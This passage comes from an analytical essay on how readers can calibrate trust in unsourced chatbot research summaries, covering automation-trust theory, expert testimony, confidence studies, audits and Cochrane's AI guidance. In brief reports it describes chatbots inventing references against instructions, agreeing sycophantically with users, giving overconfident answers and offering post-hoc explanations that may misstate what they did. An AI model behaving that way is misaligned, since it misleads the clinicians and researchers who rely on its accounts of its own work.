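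*Capability belongs to a stable, identifiable function.* An autopilot's altitude hold has a name, a switch and a manual that gives its limits, and it should work the same way tomorrow. Nobody designed the chatbot with a separate function for reporting effect sizes for discharge programmes, and its performance on that task may change with the next update. It's also unclear which track record applies, because the physician's question belongs to several groups at once. The chatbot might be right on 80% of questions about hospital care, 50% of those about effect sizes and 90% of those about well-studied topics (these figures are invented), and the physician's question is in all three groups.

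This assumption partly fails. Some functions are distinct enough to measure, and *Trial Files* measured one of them, summarizing a single abstract. Recalling a pooled estimate is a different task, and readers can learn to treat it differently.

*Users can take over the task.* A pilot can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand within seconds. The physician can look for the trials, but this might take an afternoon, and a policy analyst without library access might not be able to read them. However, the physician's task is less urgent than the pilot's and can wait a week. The assumption holds fully for a researcher with time and a good library, but only partly for most other readers.

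A physician who takes over by reading the trials learns whether the 20% was right, whereas a pilot who is flying by hand can't see how the autopilot would have performed. Lee and See suggest that a similar difficulty may be why operators' trust does not fully recover when automation improves.

Occasionally doing the work themselves might also make readers better at noticing errors. In a flight simulation that Lee and See describe, participants who took a monitoring task back from the automation for ten minutes were substantially better at detecting its failures afterwards. It is a guess that an occasional literature search would do the same for readers of summaries.

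### What a reader can know about the system

An autopilot's performance, process and purpose each give a pilot a separate reason to trust it. A reader of an unsourced summary knows much less about these aspects of the system that wrote it.

| Basis of trust | What a pilot knows | What the reader knows |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How it behaved on many earlier flights | How a few earlier answers compared with the evidence, if the reader checked any |
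| Process | What it measures and controls | How language models work in general, but not how this one produced the figure |
| Purpose | What it is for and when not to use it | That it is for answering questions |

The physician could ask the chatbot how it arrived at 20%, but the reply would be more generated text. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues warn in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) that explanations produced after the fact often do not match what a model computed. A plausible account of a literature search is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot did one.

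Purpose is the easiest of the three to learn about but the least useful here. A pilot who knows what altitude hold is for knows not to rely on it to land. A general chatbot's designers intended it for almost any question, so knowing its purpose doesn't help the physician separate good uses from bad ones.

### Is the problem with the ideal or with how people learn?

Defenders of the model can reply that people don't need firsthand experience of a system to learn how capable it is. Lee and See include reputation, gossip and organisational context among the influences on trust. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. A hospital library could ask the chatbot a hundred questions about the effects of health programmes, find that 60 answers were right, and tell the physicians. The physicians could then match their trust to the chatbot's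 capability without seeing a single trial.

Afroogh and colleagues support this approach. They want qualified experts to test and certify what AI systems produce, instead of trying to explain it afterwards. An institution could do this even for claims that come from training alone.

The reply is persuasive, but reputation helps only if it reflects what the system can do. Lee and See say that how much other people's experience influences someone depends partly on whether that person can link it to their own situation. If a colleague praises the chatbot's advice on drug doses, the physician still learns little about whether its figures on discharge programmes are reliable.

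Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, offer a way to test for this connection. They call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in capability could change the trust. Suppose someone trusts a model because its interface looks good. This trust may be correct, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models. But it is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if a worse model replaced the current one. Researchers could measure how much trust is warranted by recording people's trust before and after changing the system's real capability.

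Suppose the developer replaces the physician's chatbot with one that writes equally well but is right half as often. If the physician trusts the 20% because of the prose, their trust won't change. That trust was unwarranted even if it happened to match the old chatbot's accuracy. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. If the library repeats its test and reports that only 30 answers were right, the physicians have a reason to trust the new chatbot less.

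Jacovi and colleagues would call trust based on the library's test *extrinsic*, like trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. Trust is *intrinsic* when it comes from observing how the system reaches its conclusions, like trust in a doctor who cites respectable studies. An unsourced summary gives readers little basis for intrinsic trust. Extrinsic trust is in effect trust in the evaluation, so it is warranted only if the test questions resemble the ones people will ask.

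The model therefore fails mainly in its account of how people learn what to trust. People can learn what a system is capable of by seeing its results, reading a display or taking over the task, and an institution can do this for its staff. A deeper problem is that the system has no stable, identifiable function, so the physician has no single capability to match their trust to.

Jacovi and colleagues offer a partial answer, that people should always specify what they are trusting a system to do. They call this a *contract*. The library could define one as "gives the pooled effect from the latest Cochrane review to within five percentage points", and the chatbot would then have a definite success rate for a given set of questions. But readers still couldn't tell from that rate which answers were wrong. Jacovi and colleagues hold that trusting a model to be correct requires access to the patterns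 that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Others question whether calibration is the right goal. In *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that designers should support a process of trusting through *responsivity*, roughly the system's ability to adjust to the people who use it. John Lee also helped write the 2004 model. He and Chiou say that research on calibration has neglected how people influence automation, as well as outcomes for the whole system, such as cooperation and resilience. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Jessica Lee note that interactive AI has challenged the idea that machines do well-defined tasks under human supervision.

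A conversation with a chatbot fits their description better than a pasteurisation plant does. The physician could ask whether the 20% is a relative reduction, mention that most of the hospital's patients are over 75, and get a revised answer. If the chatbot can search, the revised figure might be more accurate. If it can't, each revision draws on the same model parameters, and the physician may trust the figure more although it is no better supported. Responsivity can clear up misunderstandings, but the physician still needs to know whether the figure is right.

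Akgün and Akgün (2026), in *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare*, set a stricter standard. They sort the outputs of medical language models into four tiers by the checking each requires. A draft letter needs only a clinician's review, while a claim about evidence needs a traceable citation to primary evidence and a formal institutional audit. The 20% would fail this standard however well the chatbot did on the library's test. But it would also rule out much of what physicians learn from each other, because colleagues rarely give references in conversation.

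### A colleague without references

Suppose the physician hears the 20% figure over lunch from a specialist in hospital discharge. Most people would think it reasonable to believe the specialist, and *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) explains why. A layperson can rationally believe a claim without evidence for it, provided they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. For example, someone who has not seen the studies could rationally believe a cancer researcher who says that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer.

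Hardwig argues that a rational person would not check everything, because nobody has enough time or training, and people who tried would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had calculated a given number in it.

This kind of dependence is justified only if the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has done the necessary inquiry, and if the chain of people relying on each other ends with someone who has the evidence. The specialist's training and job suggest that they have read the trials or a review of them. The chain then leads to the researchers who ran the trials.

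The chatbot's 20% may also come from what those researchers wrote. But it could come from a mixture of texts about other programmes, and the physician has no good reason to believe that anyone investigated the question. On Hardwig's account, this is the main difference between the two sources.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disputes Hardwig's claim that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are not evidence for the claim itself, arguing that people who rely on testimony do have evidence. If Almassi is right, the chatbot's lack of inquiry may matter less. A thermometer makes no inquiry, but its reading is evidence because it changes with the temperature. The chatbot's figure can be evidence in the same way, in which case the physician needs to know how accurate the chatbot is.

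### Five kinds of evidence about experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help. Goldman meant these for human experts, but a reader can try to apply each to a chatbot.

A novice will find it hard to judge the experts' arguments directly but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply. Goldman considers this a sign of expertise, though not a conclusive one. Quick, smooth answers are a worse sign because skilled debaters can give them too. The unsourced paragraph contains no argument, and if the physician raises an objection, a chatbot will nearly always reply quickly and smoothly. The physician therefore rarely gets the more useful signal, a failure to answer.

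The *agreement of other experts* is valuable only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose sources X and Y both assert a claim H. In a simplified notation, Goldman's formula for their combined likelihood ratio is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X, H) / P(Y | X, not H)]

The left-hand part is the weight of X alone. If Y is equally likely to repeat X's claim whether it is true or false, the right-hand part equals 1 and Y adds no weight. A guru's devoted follower is an extreme case, but the same result holds for someone who repeats the guru only 40% of the time, whether the claim is true or false.

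Suppose the chatbot's paragraph has a ratio of 3, and a second chatbot repeats the first one's true figures 80% of the time and its false ones 60% of the time. The second chatbot's agreement has a ratio of 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, and multiplying the two ratios gives 4. A physician who was 75% sure after reading the first chatbot's answer would be 80% sure after reading both.

The physician could also paste the paragraph into the rival chatbot and ask whether it is correct, but the paragraph's professional tone might make this check less reliable. Akgün and Akgün cite a test of 20 language models that accepted false medical information 31.7% of the time. When the false claims were written in the formal language of hospital discharge notes, the rate was 46.1%.

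*Credentials* are another way to use other experts' judgement. Medical examiners test a sample of what a doctor knows and infer the rest, which is reasonable because someone who can interpret one trial can usually interpret another. The inference is riskier for language models because their rate of invented references varied widely between topics in Seifi and Seyfi's test.

A hospital's approval of a chatbot may also mean little. Akgün and Akgün use the term *epistemic placebo* for oversight that looks real on paper but lacks something essential, such as a competent reviewer or a record of what the reviewer decided. Before treating the approval as evidence, the physician would have to ask what the hospital had tested.

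Evidence about *interests and biases* can be easier to obtain. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors and 5% of those with drug company sponsors. A chatbot has no career to protect, although its developer has commercial interests. The more immediate problem is that the physician can't see who paid for the research behind the 20%. If companies that sell discharge programmes funded it, the physician would have reason to discount the figure but wouldn't know it.

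Goldman thinks that a *track record* may be the best evidence. A novice can sometimes assess one without already knowing the answers, because some claims that only experts can judge today will later be obvious to everyone. In Goldman's example, only an expert can say now whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves.

The average effect of discharge programmes will never become obvious in this way. Someone who has read the trials has to compile the chatbot's record, and the physician has to trust that person. Hardwig points out that consulting one expert about another extends a layperson's dependence on experts. The physician may also need some expertise to tell whether the test questions resemble their own.

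### Can a chatbot pass these tests?

The best argument for trusting a chatbot that cannot show its evidence depends on its track record. Novices can rarely find out how often a human expert has been right, and Goldman admits that jurors have no opportunity to investigate expert witnesses. But researchers can ask a chatbot thousands of questions with known answers, far more than any specialist would agree to answer, and score it by topic. If a chatbot were right on 95% of questions like the physician's and the specialist on 80%, it would be strange to prefer the specialist merely because they had once read the trials, especially since they may not remember which trial the figure came from either.

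Critics can reply that a track record supports a new answer only if the method that produced the earlier answers will work again. The specialist's method is familiar. They read trials, remember roughly what the trials found, and often realise when a question falls outside their field. Nobody can yet say with similar confidence where a language model stops being reliable, so a high score on a thousand questions might not predict its accuracy on the next one. The physician can also challenge the specialist, who can go back to the trials and has a reputation to lose, while a chatbot that can't search can only generate more text.

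This objection shows that a useful track record must be recent and cover questions very similar to the reader's, not that only people can be reliable sources. But nobody has compiled such a record for the chatbot's figures on discharge programmes, so the specialist's 20% currently deserves more weight, as long as it comes from reading the trials. A specialist who got the figure from the same chatbot gives the reader no further reason to believe it.

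## What can take the place of missing evidence?

A physician who cannot see the trials behind a summary can look for other signs that it is right or wrong. They could ask the chatbot to rate its confidence, ask it the same question several times, or test it on other questions first. A hospital could test a tool for all its staff, and developers could train their models to indicate when they cannot answer reliably.

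Substitutes for missing evidence can bring a reader's average trust closer to the tool's accuracy, or they can help the reader tell which summaries are wrong. The second is usually more useful because it shows the reader which summaries to have a librarian check. Some measures only make readers more cautious about every summary, which helps people who trust the tool too much and harms everyone else.

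### Stated confidence

Hedges can change what readers do even when they carry no information. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other.

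| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| "I'm not sure" group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear" group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| "It's not clear" group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

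Across all eight questions, the "I'm not sure" group got 72.8% right, compared with 63.9% for people whose AI never hedged. The impersonal phrases had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Hedging reduced overreliance but did not remove it, since participants still did worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

Random hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to consult other sources, since they cannot indicate which answers are wrong. Participants said they had used their own internet search for 34% of the answers that began with "I'm not sure" and 23% of the unhedged ones.

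The benefit also depended on how often the AI was wrong. If it had been right 90% of the time and participants had behaved the same way, their accuracy would have been about 85% on answers with "I'm not sure" and 87% on those without. For the impersonal phrases, it would have been 80% and 89%. A chatbot that is usually right and hedges at random therefore makes its readers slightly less accurate. It may also lose readers, since the "I'm not sure" group was less willing to use the system again (2.91 on a 5-point scale, against 3.25).

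Hedges should be more useful if they appear where the model is likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people and three older language models. For each question, they calculated the model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Participants saw only the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

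People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal confidence was. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right from wrong answers. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, which probably meant more doubtful answers than users normally see. People may therefore overestimate a chatbot by less in ordinary use.

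This remedy works only if the confidence a model expresses follows its accuracy. To find out whether it does, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They scored the results with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and says "25%" every time scores 0.1875 on average.

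Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103 (lower is better), close to the 0.105 scored by a person with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (0.367), was one of Google's newest. This spread is a reason to test each model separately, though newer models have come out since.

The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated on average without separating right answers from wrong ones, and its score would have been 0.827 × 0.173, or about 0.143. Its actual score was lower, and therefore better, so its stated confidence carried information about individual answers. But some of that was easy to achieve, because the questions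 ranged from arithmetic to the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A model can be less confident about the kiosk than about arithmetic without knowing which of its arithmetic answers are wrong. The physician's questions about health programmes would be much more alike.

A better measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. This chance is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong, and loses more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, a reader would keep at most about 37 right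 ones and 2 wrong ones. That is still useful to a physician who can send the other 60 or so questions to a librarian, but it saves much less work than a reader might expect from 75% accuracy.

Weaker models can be very overconfident. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models that answered only 16% to 29% of a set of hard ten-option questions correctly. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. A model may already contain the information needed to correct this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracked accuracy well but was almost unrelated to the confidence the models expressed. Adjusting the expressed confidence to match the signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. A developer could make this adjustment, but the physician cannot make it from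 a chat window.

Even well-calibrated confidence is useless if nobody acts on it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes. A chatbot might state the 20% figure without qualification, then answer "55%" when the physician asks how sure it is.

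Research summaries raise two further problems that don't arise in tests with one answer per question. If a summary makes ten claims, each 90% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. "I'm 90% sure" could refer to a typical claim or to the whole paragraph, so the physician should ask how sure the model is of the figure that matters. A model's confidence in a claim is also little help in judging what the summary leaves out. The model could be rightly certain that one trial found a 20% reduction while omitting the trials that found none.

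### Asking the same question again

If the physician asks the same question in ten new conversations and gets 20% each time, the agreement mainly shows that the model consistently tends to write "20%". The answers are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because they all come from the same model.

Disagreement between answers is more informative than agreement. Suppose the physician asks the chatbot the same question ten times and gets 20% four times, 15% three times, 12% twice and 30% once. At most one of these figures is correct, so if the ten answers are typical, a single answer to this question is right at most 40% of the time. The physician has learned this without seeing any trial. Ten identical answers would set no such limit, because they could all be right or all be wrong.

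Suppose a chatbot answers 75% of questions correctly. When asked again, it gives the same answer to 90% of the questions it got right and half of those it got wrong. An answer that stays the same is then 84% likely to be right, up only 9 points, while an answer that changes is 38% likely to be right, down 37 points.

Repeated questioning can therefore improve discrimination, mostly by exposing answers that a model is making up. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that such methods can improve estimates of a model's uncertainty but require running it several times. For one question, that takes the physician a few minutes, far less time than a literature search.

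The physician can also test the chatbot by changing the question slightly. The EPPI-Centre, an evidence-synthesis research group at University College London, recommends checking whether a tool gives the same result each time and whether minor changes in the input substantially change the output. The physician could ask what discharge programmes do to readmissions, then ask in a new conversation why the programmes fail to reduce them. Language models tend to agree with their users, and Ibrahim and colleagues list this tendency among the causes of overreliance. If the chatbot supports whichever view the question implies, its support has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the physician should ignore it.

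The chatbot's answers may disagree because one gives a relative reduction and another a reduction in percentage points, or because they refer to different patients. The physician should specify the programme, patients, outcome and follow-up period before concluding that the chatbot is guessing.

### Checking a sample of answers

A reader who cannot check every summary can check some. Suppose a hospital librarian picks 30 of a chatbot's answers at random, compares each with the literature and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰. The largest error rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time comes from solving

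(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If n checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the *rule of three*). Thirty clean checks put the rate below 10%, 100 below 3%, and 300 below 1%. A single error among the 30 would raise the limit to about 15%.

The rule shows how little a few good experiences prove. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, imagine someone who shows a chatbot a photograph of an irregular mole and believes its answer that the mole is probably harmless because its last ten answers were good. Even if the person had checked all ten, they could only conclude that the error rate was below about 26% (the approximate rule gives 30%). That limit would apply to the answer about the mole only if the earlier questions were also about moles.

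An audit's result applies only to the kind of question the auditor sampled, because error rates can vary widely between topics, as Grok-4's rate of invented references did in Seifi and Seyfi's test. The auditor also learns more from checking one claim in each of 30 summaries than from checking 30 claims in one summary, because a single error, such as mixing up two trials, may make several claims in the same summary wrong.

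The test questions can also be too familiar to the model. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare a medical student who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper with one who scored 68% honestly. The 95% is a poor guide to the first student's medical knowledge. A librarian who tests a chatbot on well-known Cochrane reviews has a similar problem, because those reviews were probably in the model's training data. The model may do much worse on a question whose evidence is scattered across a few obscure trials. Recent or little-cited reviews would make a fairer test.

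The rule also assumes that the auditor notices every error. If the librarian misses half of them, 30 clean checks put the true error rate below 20% instead of 10%. If the librarian catches only 16%, as the junior clinicians did in simulated encounters, 30 clean checks rule out only error rates above about 60%. An auditor who opens the trials should catch far more errors than one who relies on memory, so reading 30 summaries and finding them plausible does not count as an audit.

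Finally, an audit is out of date once the model changes. Flemyng and Lenkewitz want reviewers to ask, among other things, whether the developer has recorded the model version and prompts, and whether performance can change over time. A hospital that audited a chatbot in March may be using a different model in June. Changing the prompt can also affect the results, as the *Trial Files* team found when a more detailed prompt made its summaries much more complete.

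Within these limits, an audit is the most direct way to improve average calibration. It does little for discrimination unless the auditor samples each type of question separately, which takes a lot of time. Showing that the error rate is below 10% for each of ten topics would take 300 checks, all without errors. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take 100 hours, which is too much for one physician but perhaps reasonable for a hospital whose staff ask the chatbot thousands of questions a year.

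### Validation by institutions

Organisations that publish systematic reviews have begun to set rules for this kind of testing. In November 2025, Cochrane issued a joint statement with the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which together cover social policy, healthcare and the environment. Flemyng and colleagues write in the statement that authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the rigour or integrity of their review. Authors remain responsible for everything in the review, including the AI's mistakes.

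Authors must report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as which studies to include, how trustworthy a study is or what conclusion the evidence supports. They generally don't need to declare help with spelling or grammar. The report should give the tool's name, version, date of use and purpose, evidence that it works in this context, its limitations, and any interest the authors have in it. Where practical, authors should also publish their prompts and the AI's outputs.

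Developers should publish how a tool works, its terms of use, its strengths and weaknesses, and complete test results, including which data they used. The organisations cannot compel developers to publish this information, but they can reject an author's justification for using a tool if its developer has not done so. The statement advises authors to consider any independent evaluations, and to run a pilot if they are unsure whether published results apply to their topic.

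The statement builds on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations for everyone involved, from reviewers to software developers. According to Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, the group posted a first version in September 2024 and expanded it to three papers in the summer of 2025. New guidance in March 2026 sorted uses of AI into five categories, which Cochrane reproduces:

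| Category | What reviewers must do |
|---|---|
| Acceptable | Acknowledge limitations, then use the output directly |
| Human verification required | Check the output carefully, typically all of it |
| Validation within the review | Test the tool on part of this review and show that it is adequate |
| Exploratory and supplementary | Refine the output extensively, or add it to the usual methods without replacing them |
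| Not acceptable | Do not rely on the output |

How reviewers can use AI depends on the task. They may use AI agents to get a first sense of a literature, but not for the formal search. They need to verify a chatbot's draft of a protocol themselves, and to validate AI that screens studies or extracts data within the review. *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* (Flemyng, 2026) reports that, by June 2026, the general advice for every tool built on a language model was to "proceed with mitigations". Reviewers should consider not proceeding if nobody has published a validation in a relevant context, or if the only performance claims come from the developer.

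The physician's paragraph combines results from several studies, and RAISE is particularly strict about this. As Thomas and Hair write, "Summarisation is not synthesis." Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* explains that synthesis involves deciding whether studies can validly be combined and testing how robust the result is, which a language model does not do when it summarises text. It interprets RAISE as saying that language models are unacceptable for pooling results across studies and advising against using them to summarise findings across studies. Nested Knowledge describes this as its own interpretation and sells software for systematic reviews, but the reading is more credible because it goes against the company's commercial interest.

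Nobody has yet agreed how accurate a tool must be. Cochrane has set provisional thresholds for CESAR, a study that compares AI tools with traditional methods in about 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. It began with two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, out of 48 submissions. Flemyng lists the thresholds, which include these:

| Measure | Minimum | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant studies the tool finds in screening | 80% | 95% |
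| Data items the tool finds | 92% | 97% |
| Major errors in extracted data | At most 3% | At most 2% |

On the two measures of what a tool finds, Cochrane will drop a tool if its result is below the minimum or if the top of its 95% confidence interval is below the target. The amount of evidence therefore matters. A tool that found 45 of 50 relevant studies would stay in, because its true rate could plausibly be above 95%. A tool that found 450 of 500 would be dropped despite having the same 90% success rate, because the top of its interval is only about 92%.

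AI tools should be compared with people, who also make mistakes. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of the data items in systematic reviews contain errors, though most are minor. They also describe a 2022 survey in which 89% of 253 reviewers and guideline developers had used an automated tool. Many had abandoned tools, and the biggest barrier was uncertainty about how well the tools worked, rather than inaccuracy. Published validation could therefore reduce both under-reliance and overreliance.

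Cochrane reported in September 2026 that its methods groups had published a separate statement on AI in rapid reviews and were helping to update the PRISMA reporting checklist to cover AI tools.

These rules apply to people who write reviews, not to a physician who asks a chatbot a question. The physician can still use the rules' test of whether anyone has validated the tool for this task. Human verification, however, requires a source to check against. To check the 20% figure, the physician would have to find the trials, and would then no longer need the chatbot's paragraph.

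### Making readers think first

Designers can also try to change how people read. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where it means interrupting a quick judgement so that a clinician has to reason. They tested three versions with a simulated AI that gave advice about food. Some participants had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

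In an experiment with 199 people, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than showing the AI's advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who enjoy it less, even though the second group is more likely to over-rely on AI, as Ibrahim and colleagues note.

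Prompting people to think does not give them new information. A specialist who must write down an estimate before reading the summary may remember a trial that contradicts the summary, and so become better at spotting errors. A policy analyst who is new to the field has little relevant knowledge to recall and may become more cautious about all claims, right or wrong.

Results with language models are similar. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered logic and estimation questions, read a language model's advice and answered again. The study's three interventions reduced overreliance but generally did not make reliance more appropriate.

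Forcing readers to take an extra step also slows them down each time. If the step takes 30 seconds and a physician reads 20 summaries a day, it adds ten minutes a day, and a physician who finds this annoying may switch to a chatbot without it. People can also start clicking through mandatory checkpoints, like those in the CoSLR system for literature reviews, without reading them. It would make more sense to interrupt readers only when the stakes are high or the model is unsure, but that again requires a usable measure of the model's confidence.

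One version takes little effort and needs no special software. Before asking the chatbot, the physician can write down a rough estimate, say a 10% reduction, and what they would do if it were true. If the chatbot then gives 20%, the physician can see how much an unsourced paragraph is changing their estimate, and whether that change would affect their decision.

### Rules for the models

Developers could spare readers some of this work by making models state their limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks the possible outcomes for an uncertain model, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) asks them to acknowledge relevant uncertainty or ignorance and to avoid expressing more or less confidence than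 they have. It also lists honesty about what one has and has not done as a standard of good professional work, so a model that ran no search should not imply that it did.

A model that followed these rules might tell the physician, "I recall a reduction of somewhere between 10% and 20%, but I have not searched for trials and cannot name one." The summary would still be unsourced, but the physician would know that the figure came from training and how precise it was meant to be. If models made such statements only when they were true, readers could tell which answers came from memory and which were supported by retrieved evidence.

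Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, so readers also need tests of how the models actually behave. Existing tests cover some of that behavior. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best-calibrated models, yet its stated confidence was lower than its accuracy on all four types of question. The three models that Seifi and Seyfi tested invented references despite an instruction not to. OpenAI's comparison of two of its 2025 models showed that models from the same company can differ greatly in how readily they admit ignorance.

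In all of these tests, the researchers asked for a probability, a reference or a short answer, whereas the physician asked for none of these and got a confident paragraph. Researchers could test the physician's situation more closely by requesting ordinary research summaries, without mentioning sources or uncertainty, on questions where the evidence ranges from plentiful to nonexistent. They could then count how many summaries include a statement that the model has not searched, and check whether the summaries contain more hedging on the claims that turn out to be false.
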